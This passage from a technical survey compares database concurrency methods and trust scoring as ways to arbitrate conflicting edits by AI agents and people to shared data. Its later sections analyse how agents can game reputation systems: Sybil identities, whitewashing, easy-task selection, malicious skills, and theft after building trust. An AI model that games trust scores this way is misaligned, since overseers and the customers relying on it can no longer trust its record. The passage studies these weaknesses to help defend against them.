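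Serializability doesn't determine which serial order the outcome matches. Adding first leaves both numbers at 300, doubling first leaves both at 200, and both results are serializable. Eswaran and colleagues give a similar example with airline bookings. Under any correct schedule, no seat is sold twice and no passenger is refused while a seat is free, but different correct schedules can assign the seats differently.

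In the earlier example, two agents read the page at the same time, the scheduling agent to make the status match the table and the hours agent to make the table match the status. Under two-phase locking, each locks what it reads and then asks to change what the other has locked. Both would wait forever, which is a deadlock, so the system has to abort one of them. If it aborts the hours agent, the status changes and both parts of the page show the shop as closed; if it aborts the scheduling agent, the table changes and both show it as open.

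The choice of victim therefore determines what customers see. Eswaran and colleagues left that choice to other research. Bernstein and colleagues recommend aborting whichever transaction wastes the least work, for example one that has done little so far or is part of several deadlocks. That is sensible for a database, but the choice doesn't depend on whether the shop is actually open.

A lock manager could instead give each actor a priority, but this would only determine who gets the lock first, not whose change stands, which is what authority determines in an arbitration rule. Suppose the table still lists Monday as closed and the owner has higher priority than the scheduling agent. The owner gets the lock first and writes "open", then the agent gets it and writes "closed". The result is serializable, but the agent has overwritten the owner's change because the owner went first.

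### Older transactions first

Wait-die and wound-wait are two rules that prevent deadlock by comparing ages. In their course notes, Huang and Jain (2022), in *Transactions and Concurrency II*, define a transaction's priority as its age, the current time minus its start time. The rules differ in what happens when a transaction wants a lock that another one holds:

- Under wait-die, an older transaction waits for a younger holder. A younger transaction that wants an older one's lock aborts and restarts.
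- Under wound-wait, an older transaction forces a younger holder to abort and restart. A younger transaction waits for an older holder.

Under wait-die, a transaction waits only for younger ones, and under wound-wait, only for older ones, so transactions can't wait for each other in a circle. A transaction that restarts keeps its original timestamp, and new transactions always get later ones, so only the limited number of transactions that started earlier can make it restart. Once those have finished, it is the oldest, and no other transaction can make it restart.

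If an aborted transaction got a new timestamp at each restart, it would become the youngest again and could keep losing forever. In *Database System Concepts*, Silberschatz, Korth and Sudarshan call it starvation when a system always chooses the same transaction to abort. They recommend making a transaction less likely to be chosen the more times it has been rolled back.

Both rules would favour the scheduling agent, which started at 8:55, over the owner, who started at 8:57. If the agent held the lock on the status, the owner would wait for it under wound-wait, or abort and retry under wait-die. A recency bound does the opposite and eventually excludes old proposals. The treatment differs because databases use age to measure how long a transaction has waited, while arbiters use it to estimate how outdated the information might be.

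### Checking for changes before writing

Yang and colleagues point out that an agent that holds a lock blocks the others while it reasons. The alternative is optimistic validation, in which actors work without locks and the system checks at the end whether anything they relied on has changed. If so, it rejects the write and the actor can try again. When a long run ends in rejection, its computation is wasted.

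In Thomas's 1976 system, each update request lists the values it is based on, with their timestamps, and the sites that hold copies vote on it. A site rejects the request if any of those values is out of date. Two requests conflict if one would change a value that the other relies on.

In Thomas's example, x is 1 and y is 2. One program requests to set x to y, and another to set y to x. Accepting both would swap the values, although running the programs one at a time in either order would make them equal. A request needs votes from a majority of the sites, and a site can't vote for two conflicting requests. Since any two majorities share at least one site, at most one request can succeed. A fixed priority among the sites prevents a stalemate in which each request collects half the votes.

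The version identifiers in Zhan and colleagues' smart home are a newer form of the same check.

Thomas argued that the system resolves every request in a finite time, provided that the sites can communicate. But rejecting a request counts as resolving it, so a slow actor may have every request rejected. Optimistic validation therefore favours fast actors, whatever their rank. For example, suppose other actors change the relevant data at random, once a minute on average. The probability that an agent's information is still current after a run of t minutes is then e^(−t). For a 45-second run this is 47%, so the agent needs about two attempts on average. For a five-minute run it is 0.7%, so the agent needs about 148.

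### Merging changes and keeping both

Some systems let copies of data diverge and repair them afterwards. Bayou, a 1990s research system for computers that were often offline, attaches to every write a check for conflicts and a merge procedure that runs if the check finds one. The application's programmer therefore defines what counts as a conflict and what happens when one occurs.

Bayou would suit the shop well. The scheduling agent could submit "closed" with the check "is Monday still listed as closed?" and the merge procedure "if not, set the status to the one in the table". At 8:58 the check fails and the procedure writes "open", so nobody has to rank the agent against the owner. Bayou's copies end up identical if they run the same writes in the same order and the procedures are deterministic. A language model would be a risky merge procedure because each copy might get a different answer,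 unless the system ran the model once and distributed the result. Either way, Bayou doesn't guarantee that the procedure is a good one.

Dynamo, a storage system that Amazon built for services such as its shopping cart, can keep both versions of an entry when neither of two writes was based on the other. It treats the versions as conflicting "siblings" and returns both to the next program that reads the entry. That program merges them and writes back the result. Jlassi and colleagues say that in practice Dynamo resolves conflicts by last-writer-wins, an option that individual services could choose.

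Escalating a conflict to a person resembles having a program merge the conflicting versions, but it can be much slower. A program can merge two shopping carts in milliseconds, while a person may take hours. In the meantime, a system with pending claims, like that of Jlassi and colleagues, keeps both versions but shows only one.

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, avoid having to choose between conflicting changes by restricting data to forms that always merge. If two copies of a stock counter each record one sale, the merged counter records two. Copies that have received the same changes provably hold the same value, whatever order the changes arrived in. But if one copy says "open" and another says "closed", there is no natural way to combine them, so the designer still has to pick a rule, such as "closed beats open". CRDTs also can't enforce a shared limit by themselves. If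 two agents each spend 80 euros from a budget of 100 before their copies synchronise, the merged copies will show 160 euros spent.

### Consensus and leases

Consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft let a group of computers agree on a single sequence of changes even if some of them crash. Two changes conflict if they compete for the same position in the sequence, and the protocol chooses the one that a majority of the computers accepts, usually after a temporary leader proposes it. The protocols guarantee that no two computers ever settle on different changes for one position. They can't also guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one computer may crash without warning, so real systems depend on timeouts. Jlassi and colleagues observe that agreeing on which write comes first doesn't determine which claim is true.

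A lease is a lock that expires, so a crashed holder can't block everyone forever. This causes a problem when the holder is merely slow. Suppose the scheduling agent takes a two-minute lease on the status at 8:55 and is still reasoning when the lease expires. The owner takes a new lease at 8:57 and writes "open". The agent has not detected that its lease has ended and writes "closed" at 8:58.

A fencing token, a number that increases with each new lease, prevents this. The resource rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. If the agent's lease has number 33 and the owner's has 34, the resource accepts the owner's "open" and rejects the agent's late "closed". The method always favors the most recent leaseholder, but it does not determine who should get the next lease.

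A recency bound also sets a deadline, but it doesn't reserve anything. Nobody else can change the status during a lease, whereas a proposal with a ten-minute recency bound can be out of date after ten seconds. The execution contract described by He and Yu is closer to a lease. It turns an approved proposal into permission for one action on one resource until a set time, and the agent receives short-lived credentials that enforce those limits. The agent can't act after its permission expires, but the approved action may still rest on an old reading.

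### Votes as a counterpart to trust scores

Trust scores seem to resemble a classical technique, weighted voting, which gives some copies of the data more votes than others. A read must collect r votes and a write must collect w, with r + w greater than the total number of votes, so every read reaches at least one copy with the latest write. Administrators typically give more votes to fast or reliable machines. The weights affect speed and availability, but they don't indicate whether the content of a write is right.

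Byzantine protocols are designed for systems in which some computers may send false messages. With 3f + 1 computers, they tolerate up to f faulty ones. Decisions need 2f + 1 votes, and any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, so at least one computer that isn't faulty belongs to both. The protocol works without identifying the faulty computers, but someone must correctly estimate the maximum number there could be.

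A designer could use trust scores as votes in such a protocol, which would work as long as the liars had less than a third of the total weight. But the weighting can make a group more fragile. If four agents have scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the most trusted agent has 37.5% of the weight and can break the guarantee alone. With equal votes, the group would tolerate any single liar.

Computers can also approve conflicting changes if the scores that weight their votes change during a vote. If three computers have 3, 1 and 1 votes, the first is a majority by itself. If the weights then change to 1, 1 and 1, the other two are a majority without it. These majorities share no member, so they can approve conflicting changes unless the protocol finishes every decision under one set of weights before it adopts the next.

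Honest voters in a Byzantine protocol also follow the same fixed rules, whereas honest AI agents can make the same mistake, especially if they run on the same model. Truth discovery seems a closer counterpart to trust scores. Jlassi and colleagues describe it as a family of data integration methods that jointly estimate how reliable sources are and whether their claims are true. These methods work on a collection of claims at once, so they are awkward for an arbiter that must decide on a single write immediately.

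### When ranking by score makes copies agree

Suppose several copies of the shop's page receive the same proposals in different orders, and each copy keeps the highest-scoring one. They will all end up with the same winner if the ranking is a fixed total order, which means that any two different proposals have a definite order and that it is the same everywhere and at all times. Picking the maximum then has three properties:

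- It is commutative: max(a, b) = max(b, a), so the order of arrival doesn't matter.
- It is associative: max(max(a, b), c) = max(a, max(b, c)), so copies can combine partial results in any grouping.
- It is idempotent: max(a, a) = a, so receiving a proposal twice does no harm.

Equal scores need a further tie-break, such as a unique proposal number. Johnson and Thomas used site identifiers for this purpose. The argument fails with a tie band because the winner then depends on the order of arrival, as the earlier example with three claims showed.

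The argument also fails if each copy looks up a trust score when it merges. Suppose agents A and B have equal authority. One copy compares their proposals at 9:00, when A's trust is 0.82 and B's is 0.80, and keeps A's. Another copy compares them at 9:05, after A's trust has fallen to 0.78, and keeps B's. Both copies have now seen every proposal, so neither will compare them again, and they can disagree indefinitely. The same failure can occur if each copy measures an age against its own current time.

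Version numbers on the trust table help only if the copies also agree on which version to use. A rule that compares two proposals under the newer of the versions in force when they arose can apply different trust values to the same proposal. Suppose A and B wrote their proposals under version 1, and C wrote one under version 2, after A's trust had fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. The rule would then use 0.9 for A when comparing it with B, but 0.6 when comparing it with C.

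| Proposals | Version | Trust scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.9 and 0.8 | A |
| B and C | 2 | 0.8 and 0.7 | B |
| A and C | 2 | 0.6 and 0.7 | C |

Each of the three proposals beats one of the others and loses to the other. A copy that compares A with B first ends with C, and a copy that compares B with C first ends with A.

The simplest remedy is for a trusted service to stamp the score on each proposal when the actor submits it. A then keeps 0.9, B 0.8 and C 0.7, and A wins everywhere. Alternatively, the copies can use one agreed version for the entire comparison. However, a stamped proposal keeps its high score even if its author turns out to be dishonest a minute later. To withdraw it, the system would have to send every copy a separate cancellation.

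Jlassi and colleagues' system records fixed values for the authority of a claim's evidence and the resulting evidence score, but not for the trust score. This is harmless as long as one store makes each decision, but independent copies could reach different decisions. He and Yu compare their system with CRDTs and say that it adds authority, policy and time limits to the merging of changes. Systems that use a continuously updated trust score or a limit based on the current time lose the property that lets CRDTs work without central control. He and Yu's prototype avoids disagreement because a central policy engine makes the decisions and the system derives its state from a single ordered log.

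### Starvation under fixed ranks

Copies can agree on a ranking under which the same actor always loses. Suppose the hours agent has a low rank, the arbiter accepts one proposal a minute, and each minute there is an independent 90% chance that a higher-ranked rival is waiting. With a recency bound of ten minutes, the hours agent's proposal has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of losing ten times in a row and expiring. If a rival is always waiting, the hours agent never succeeds.

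He and Yu's progress guarantee doesn't rule this out. They write that in a fair execution environment every admissible contract will execute, and that "No valid mutation is indefinitely starved", but they define admissible as "non-conflicting, highest-priority". The hours agent's proposal may be valid in every other respect, but it isn't admissible while a higher-ranked rival is waiting. The sentence about starvation is true only if "valid" also means "highest-priority", and then it doesn't protect an actor that keeps losing. The recency bound doesn't help either, because the agent's proposals would keep expiring instead of waiting indefinitely.

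Lamport's method also ranks the processes, but every request eventually succeeds because he uses rank only to break ties between equal timestamps. A process that has just had its turn gets a later timestamp for its next request, so it can't keep overtaking one that is already waiting. In He and Yu's formula, rank is part of the main score, and waiting doesn't raise that score.

The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a proposal's priority as it waits:

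priority = α × authority + β × trust + γ × waiting time

With α = 0.72, β = 0.28 and γ = 0.01 per minute, a proposal from an agent with authority 0.6 starts 0.288 behind one from an owner with authority 1.0 and the same trust. After about 29 minutes, it outranks any new proposal from that owner. The authority and trust terms together can't differ by more than 1, so no new proposal can overtake one that has waited 100 minutes. Only the limited number of proposals already in the queue can go ahead of it, so starvation is impossible.

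This kind of ageing is also compatible with agreement between copies. All waiting proposals gain priority at the same rate, so the difference in priority between any two never changes. The system can therefore give each proposal a fixed number, its original score minus γ times its submission time, and always pick the highest. The arbiter should set the submission time, or an actor could gain priority by backdating its proposal.

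A ten-minute recency bound would defeat this, because a proposal could gain at most 0.1 before it expired. The solution is to record two times for each proposal: when the actor joined the queue and when it last read the relevant data. An actor with outdated data must read it again but keeps its place, like a transaction that restarts with its original timestamp.

Ageing makes sense when actors are waiting for a turn, such as several agents that need to edit the same file, but much less sense when they want incompatible outcomes. An agent whose "closed" stayed in the queue would overrule the owner after half an hour just because it had waited. A long wait in such a conflict should probably lead to escalation. Bernstein and colleagues describe a similar threshold for locks, where readers may jump ahead of a waiting writer only until the writer has waited too long.

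### Agreement on a wrong answer

Eswaran and colleagues' theorem explicitly assumes that each transaction, run alone, leaves the data consistent. Thomas likewise makes applications responsible for most of what concerns the data's meaning, and his sites check only that a request's information is current. These assumptions were reasonable for programs that people had written and tested for one task, but they are weaker for an agent that decides what to do as it goes along.

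Even a consistent database can be wrong. The scheduling agent read about a burst water pipe and inferred that the shop must be shut. It could hold every lock it needs, use current data and write "closed" in both the status and the table. Every copy of the page would then show the shop as closed while it was still open and the owner was serving customers.

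## How trust scores are computed and why they can mislead

Each way of computing a trust score depends on assumptions about which outcomes count, how fast actors change and whether they adapt to the scoring.

### From a record to a number

The simplest trust score is the success ratio, the number of correct outcomes divided by the total. Jlassi and colleagues use it in CRT, so a newcomer's score goes from 0.5 to perfect after one success.

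Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat an actor's chance of success as unknown. Before any feedback, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, and each outcome shifts the estimate. The expected value is

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A newcomer scores 0.5, and an actor with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 0.8. A partly satisfactory job can count as half good and half bad.

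The Wilson lower bound is more cautious. It is the low end of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, and CRT uses it for high-stakes decisions. For a success ratio p over n outcomes, with z = 1.96:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Record | Success ratio | Beta score | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
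| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The choice of formula matters a lot when a policy uses a score cutoff. In He and Yu's policy, for example, an agent with a score of at least 0.8 may overwrite the owner's recent change. A new agent meets this cutoff after one success under the success ratio, three in a row under the Beta score, and 16 in a row under the Wilson bound.

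### Counting some raters more than others

All three formulas need somebody to judge whether an outcome was good. If other agents do the rating, the arbiter must also decide how much weight to give each rater. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) addresses this problem for file-sharing networks, where strangers could pass off fake files as real ones. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts the algorithm to agents that maintain a shared knowledge base.

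Each agent divides its trust among the agents it has rated positively, in shares that add up to 1. The system then repeats one calculation until the values settle:

new trust of j = (1 − ε) × Σᵢ (share that i gives j × trust of i) + ε × (seed share of j)

The sum makes a rating from a trusted agent count for more. The last term gives a fraction ε of all trust to "seed" agents that an administrator has endorsed.

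Suppose the shop's owner endorses a reviewing agent, which exchanges ratings only with the hours agent. Two other agents, X and Y, praise only each other. With ε at 0.1, X and Y end up with no trust, because none reaches them from outside. But if the hours agent gives X a tenth of its trust, X and Y together end up with 30% of the trust in the system, because trust that enters the pair circulates between them and leaves only through ε. If X passed its trust back to the reviewing agent instead of to Y, X would hold about 4%.

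Adding a hundred more members to the ring wouldn't raise its total, so the method limits what fake identities can gain. It is less effective at limiting the effect of one careless rating. Raising ε to 0.3 would cut the pair's share to about 9%, but it would also raise the seed agent's share from 37% to 54%, making the administrator's choice of seed more important. The method also assumes that agents that do good work judge others well.

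Johnson computes an agent's voting weight as a weighted average of its Beta score and its EigenTrust value. The two are on different scales. EigenTrust values add up to 1 across all agents, so with 100 agents the average is 0.01, while a Beta score starts at 0.5. Unless the system rescales the values, EigenTrust will barely affect the weight.

### What idleness does to a score

CRT moves the score of an idle agent towards 0.5, halving the distance every 30 days:

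score now = 0.5 + (last score − 0.5) × 2^(−days / 30)

An agent with a score of 0.95 drops below 0.8 after about 17.5 days, even if it is as good as ever. An agent that updates the shop's holiday hours every three months would start each update with a score of about 0.56. The rule also helps bad agents. An agent that earned a score of 0.10 rises to 0.30 after a month and 0.45 after three months, without having done anything right.

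Johnson's decay instead multiplies both parameters of the Beta score, roughly the numbers of good and bad outcomes, by the same factor for each idle round (e^(−0.01) in the paper's simulation). Their ratio doesn't change, so the mean stays the same and only the confidence falls. The score then drops faster if the agent starts to fail. An agent with parameters of 95 and 5 has a score of 0.95, and it would take 19 failures in a row to bring that below 0.8. After 69 idle rounds it would take 10, and after 230 it would take two.

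After a long absence, new outcomes change an agent's score more. This seems a better way to treat absence, since an agent doesn't become mediocre just because nobody has seen it for two months. But the method protects the shared resource only if the arbiter takes the confidence into account. Johnson writes that inactive agents lose influence, yet the formula for voting weight uses only the mean, so the Beta part of the weight stays the same until new outcomes arrive.

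Applying the Wilson bound to the shrunken counts would solve this. The score of the agent with 95 good outcomes and 5 bad ones would fall from 0.89 to 0.66 over 230 idle rounds, while the score of an agent with 5 good outcomes and 95 bad ones would stay close to zero.

CRT's formulas also don't specify how to update an idle agent's score when it returns. If the system recalculates the ratio from lifetime totals, an agent with 950 successes in 1,000 attempts whose score has drifted to 0.6 would jump back to 0.95 after one more success.

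### Scores that lag behind a change

The Beta model assumes that each actor's chance of success never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. If an agent with 950 successes in 1,000 tasks suddenly starts failing every time, its lifetime average drops below 0.8 only after 188 failures. At 20 tasks a day, that takes more than nine days. Using the Wilson bound reduces the number of failures only to 155. CRT's decay doesn't help, because it applies to idle agents and this one works every day.

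The lag is even worse for an agent that improves. If an agent has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts when its developer fixes the fault, it then needs 1,500 successes in a row to reach a score of 0.8.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Whenever a new rating arrives, the system multiplies all older feedback by this factor. With a factor of 0.95, the whole record never carries more weight than about 20 outcomes. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time then scores about 0.91, and three failures in a row take it below 0.8. The drawback is a noisier score, since a short run of bad luck has the same effect as a real decline. The forgetting also depends on the number of ratings rather than on time, so an idle agent keeps its score indefinitely.

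Another remedy is to make trust slow to gain and fast to lose. Suppose a success adds 0.01 and a failure subtracts 0.10. An agent that fails 5% of the time gains 0.0045 per task on average and eventually reaches the top of the scale, while one that fails 10% of the time loses 0.001 per task and sinks to the bottom. The break-even failure rate is about 9.1%, so agents with nearly equal failure rates can end up at opposite ends of the scale, and the score no longer estimates how often an agent succeeds. If rivals supply the ratings, one false complaint also cancels the gain from ten successes.

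### A different agent under the same name

An agent's operator can switch to another model, rewrite the prompt or add a tool without changing the agent's name. The old score then describes the agent as it was before the change.

An agent's tools can change without the operator doing anything. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) examines "skills", third-party extensions that give an agent abilities such as searching the web or querying a database. In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework in which skills run with all of the agent's system privileges. An agent that has reliably corrected opening hours for a year could install a malicious skill and keep its trust score.

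Bhardwaj gives each skill its own trust score, which decays if nobody maintains the skill. Scores multiply along chains of dependencies, so a chain of three skills that each score 0.9 gets 0.9³, or about 0.73. A lockfile records exactly which version of each skill the agent uses.

An arbiter could go further and attach the trust score to a fingerprint of the model, the prompt and the lockfile, so that any change starts a new record. That would penalise routine maintenance, and an operator might put off a security fix to keep a good score. A gentler rule would keep the mean after a change but cut the counts to a tenth. The agent with 950 successes in 1,000 would then have 95 in 100, and 19 failures in a row would bring its score below 0.8. Neither rule works if a provider changes a hosted model without changing its name or telling anyone.

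### Early leads that last

An arbiter's decisions also affect what evidence it has. The system carries out winning proposals, which allows their results to be checked, but it usually discards losing ones, so a losing proposal adds nothing to the actor's track record even if it was right.

Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time and agent B 95% of the time. They have equal authority, both start with a success ratio of 0.5, and the arbiter always picks the agent with the higher ratio. A goes first and is right, which raises its ratio to 1.0. B now gets a turn only if A's ratio falls below 0.5, which requires A's failures to outnumber its successes. The probability of this ever happening is (0.4/0.6)², or about 44%, so there is a 56% chance that the much better agent never gets to act.

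Johnson's system has a related problem, because it counts a vote as good when it matches the final decision. That decision depends on the agents' weights, which depend on their earlier votes. An agent that correctly votes against a mistaken majority loses reputation and so has less weight next time. Johnson argues that honest agents will gain influence over time, but acknowledges that the argument is circular because it assumes they already have most of the weight. The process can maintain an honest majority but can't be relied on to create one. The system partly corrects for mistaken majorities by penalising everyone who approved an entry that a later dispute overturns.

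Jlassi and colleagues avoid the circle by updating trust only after someone outside the system has judged an outcome. This is probably the most important safeguard for a trust score, but judging takes time and labour, and a score based on a few cases has a wide margin of error. The judge also has to assess losing proposals, or B will still have no record.

Someone can check a factual claim afterwards, such as whether the shop was open at 8:58, whichever proposal won. Judging a rejected plan to reorganise a codebase is much harder, because nobody knows how the plan would have turned out. An arbiter could sometimes let the lower-scoring agent win to learn more about that agent, but this means deliberately choosing what looks like the worse proposal, which is a bad idea when the change is irreversible.

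### Easy tasks and one large betrayal

An agent can earn a high score by choosing easy tasks. Suppose one agent takes 100 easy tasks and gets 98 right. A second agent takes 50 easy tasks and gets all of them right, then takes 50 hard ones and gets 35 right. The first scores 0.98 and the second 0.85, although the second did better on the easy tasks and was the only one to attempt the hard ones. Johnson considers selective participation undetectable under the protocol because each of the agent's actions follows the rules.

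Jøsang and Ismail describe a similar scheme involving more money, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail call a reputation an asset that its owner can "cash in" through a single fraud.

They suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction. If every sale counts equally, a seller with 200 honest sales of $10 each has a Beta score of 201/202, or 0.995. If every $1,000 of sales counts as one good outcome, the same seller has two good outcomes and a score of 3/4, or 0.75. That is a more sensible score for someone now offering an expensive painting, but an honest seller of cheap goods may never get a high score. For an arbiter, somebody would also have to put a value on each kind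 of change, such as correcting the hours or deleting a customer list.

Keeping a separate score for each subject area partly addresses both problems. In CRT, an agent that has earned trust in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine, and the system never falls back on an overall average. The drawback is that each score rests on less evidence. An agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks has a Wilson bound of 0.83, but if the tasks and successes are spread evenly over ten areas, its bound in each is only 0.60. The areas also have to be narrow enough to separate easy work from hard work, which leaves even less evidence for each score.

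### New names and many names

An agent with a bad record can drop its identity and return under a new one, which is called *whitewashing*. In CRT, this benefits any agent whose score is below the starting value, unless registration is difficult.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyse whitewashing as a repeated game. In each round, randomly paired players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Anyone can take a new name for free.

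If everybody cooperates with newcomers, a player can defect, change names and be welcomed back. One solution is to require newcomers to cooperate with established players, who often defect in return. Established players then have a reason to behave well, because changing names would mean being treated as a newcomer again. Friedman and Resnick report a real example from online trading of playing cards, where the newcomer had to mail a card first and hope that the other trader would reciprocate.

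The dues are unfair to honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. A rule of distrusting newcomers only after someone has misbehaved fails because, in a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. The unavoidable loss is modest in the model. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1.

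A low starting trust score serves the same purpose as dues. The Wilson bound starts new identities low, since each needs 16 straight successes to reach 0.8. Honest new agents face the same probation, and they may find it hard to collect successes if established agents keep winning the conflicts.

Friedman and Resnick also consider these alternatives:

- An entry fee makes each new name cost money. It lets others trust newcomers immediately, but a fee high enough to deter rich players keeps poorer ones out.
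- A bond is a deposit that a misbehaving player forfeits. It needs a central authority to decide what counts as misbehaviour.
- A once-in-a-lifetime identifier is a pseudonym that an intermediary issues only once per person in each community. With suitable encryption, the intermediary can certify the pseudonym without learning which one the person uses.

The third option looks best in their model because it doesn't punish honest newcomers or exclude the poor. With AI agents, however, the identifier would have to belong to the principal. If each agent could get its own, a principal could get a new identifier by starting another agent.

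In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker uses many identities at once. Jlassi and colleagues cite John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for this problem. Johnson limits such attacks by giving every new identity a fixed minimum weight. If the minimum is 0.05 and a trusted agent has a weight of 1, an attacker needs 20 new identities to match that agent. This would give some protection against people, but Johnson notes that a program can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. A cap on each agent's weight has the same weakness, because an attacker can spread influence over several identities that each stay below the cap. Johnson therefore recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and imposing registration costs on the operators behind them. Both measures would again burden honest operators too.

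### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which agents have no lasting identity. An agent with a better and longer record attracts more business. In each period it can either work honestly for a fee, or take part of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. A good reputation makes honesty more valuable because it brings in future fees, but it also increases the amount the agent can steal.

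The numbers that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations show how this can go wrong. An agent earns 6% of the money it handles, or can steal 70% of it. Say that a perfect reputation attracts €1,000 per period, that starting again costs €50, and that a euro in the next period is worth 90 cents today. In the simplest version of the model, where reputation hardly changes from one period to the next, the agent's choice is:

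- Honest work brings in €60 per period, which is worth 60/(1 − 0.9) = €600 in total.
- Theft brings in €700, minus €50 for the restart, plus about €5 for the business the new identity will attract, or €655 in total.

So the agent with the perfect reputation steals. An agent that handles only €300 per period stays honest, because it would get €180 from honest work and about €165 from theft. Theft becomes more profitable once an agent handles about €446 per period. With these numbers, customers should worry most about the market's most trusted agents.

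The result depends heavily on how much the agent, or whoever runs it, values future income. If a euro in the next period is worth 95 cents now, honestly handling €1,000 per period is worth €1,200, and theft no longer pays. In general, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if the share an agent can steal exceeds the present value of its future fees per euro handled.

Gatta and colleagues' main remedy is a stake, a deposit proportional to the business the agent handles, which the agent loses if it cheats. Suppose the deposit is 10%, or €100, and tying up that money costs the agent 3% per period. Honest work is now worth (60 − 3)/(1 − 0.9) = €570, while theft is worth about €555 after the agent loses its deposit. The stake makes honest work the better choice, but only by about €15.

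It also costs honest agents money, €30 of the €600 in this example. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never increases the effort that agents who stay honest put into their work, and may reduce it, because extra business becomes less profitable. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suspect that a very large stake could backfire if tying up the money cost more than the agent earned in fees, but leave that case to future work.

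In the model, a cheating agent always loses its stake. If the market detected only 80% of thefts, the expected loss would be €80 instead of €100, theft would be worth at least €575, and the agent would steal again. A stake therefore depends on reliable outside judgment, just as a trust score does. It is also easier to set a stake for an agent that handles payments than for the shop's scheduling agent, because somebody would first have to decide what an hour of wrongly showing "closed" costs the owner.

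## Tests of complete arbitration systems

Researchers can use a formula to predict which proposal would win a conflict. To measure how often the right proposal wins, they have to run a complete system on conflicts whose right answers they know, and preferably run a simpler rule on the same conflicts for comparison.

### OpenKedge's demonstrations

He and Yu did neither, so their evaluation of OpenKedge is closer to a demonstration than a test. In one simulated scenario, a human operator proposed "open" while an agent proposed "closed", and the system rejected the agent's proposal because the human ranked higher. In another, agents of equal rank raced to overwrite the same data, and the system carried out the "most recent, highest-trust intent". He and Yu don't report what happened when the newest proposal came from the less trusted agent, although their formula implies that the more trusted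 agent's proposal would win.

They also simulated two failures in cloud computing. In the first, an agent proposed deleting a server that it wrongly believed was unused. The system checked a live map of the infrastructure, found that other services depended on the server, and rejected the proposal. In the second, the system blocked an agent's proposal to shrink a cluster of servers during peak traffic. Each test involved a single proposal, so there was no conflict to arbitrate. The tests are better evidence for checking any proposal against current data before acting on it.

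He and Yu load-tested the system with 10,000 concurrent proposals from several actors about shared records. Repeated runs produced identical approvals, logs and final states. Evaluating the policies took 11 ms on average, and the system peaked at 3,200 changes a second. At that rate the workload lasts about three seconds, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would perform over a full day of heavy use.

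These results show that the prototype applies its rules quickly and consistently, but not that the rules produce good decisions. He and Yu include no baseline, report no error rate for contested decisions, and don't vary the weights or test the system with manipulated or outdated trust scores. In the first scenario, the prototype would have rejected the agent's "closed" even if the agent had been right.

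### CRT against last-writer-wins

Jlassi and colleagues did compare CRT, which averages recency, evidence and trust, with last-writer-wins. They used three benchmarks with known answers:

- PHEME consists of real rumours on Twitter, with 1,950 usable cases from nine events. A program judged the evidence by looking for words that express support or doubt.
- QACC has 495 usable questions and 4,823 sources, which language models from three providers processed. Recency and trust stayed at 0.5 for every claim, so only evidence could separate them.
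- MSM is a synthetic benchmark with 3,456 cases, in which sources differ in reliability and in the type of evidence they offer.

Coverage is the share of cases that a rule decides, and selective accuracy is the share of those decisions that are right. An incorrect overwrite is a decision for a wrong claim when the right one was available. The table gives incorrect overwrites as a share of decided cases. Jlassi and colleagues couldn't measure these for PHEME, because its labels apply to whole discussion threads.

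| Benchmark and rule | Selective accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy over all cases | Incorrect overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME, CRT | 17.7% | 73.7% | 13.0% | – |
| PHEME, last-writer-wins | 16.0% | 100% | 16.0% | – |
| QACC, CRT | 42.2% | 20.6% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| QACC, last-writer-wins | 38.4% | 89.5% | 34.3% | 12.2% |
| MSM, CRT | 69.2% | 57.7% | 39.9% | 12.7% |
| MSM, last-writer-wins | 58.8% | 96.6% | 56.8% | 23.3% |

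CRT's selective accuracy is higher on all three benchmarks, but only the gain on MSM is statistically significant. The gains on PHEME (p = 0.20) and QACC (p = 0.48) could easily be due to chance. The reductions in incorrect overwrites are statistically significant on both benchmarks that allow the comparison.

CRT has lower accuracy over all cases than last-writer-wins because this measure counts every undecided case as an error. On MSM, CRT left 1,342 more cases undecided than last-writer-wins. It made 759 fewer wrong decisions and 583 fewer right ones.

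Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an undecided case is compared with an incorrect overwrite. On MSM, CRT made 523 fewer incorrect overwrites but left 1,342 more cases undecided, so it is the better choice if an incorrect overwrite does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as an undecided case. On QACC, it made 50 fewer incorrect overwrites and left 341 more cases undecided, which raises the threshold to 6.8. A hospital would probably accept either ratio for its patient records. For the shop's opening status, even 2.6 might be too high, because a customer is waiting for an answer.

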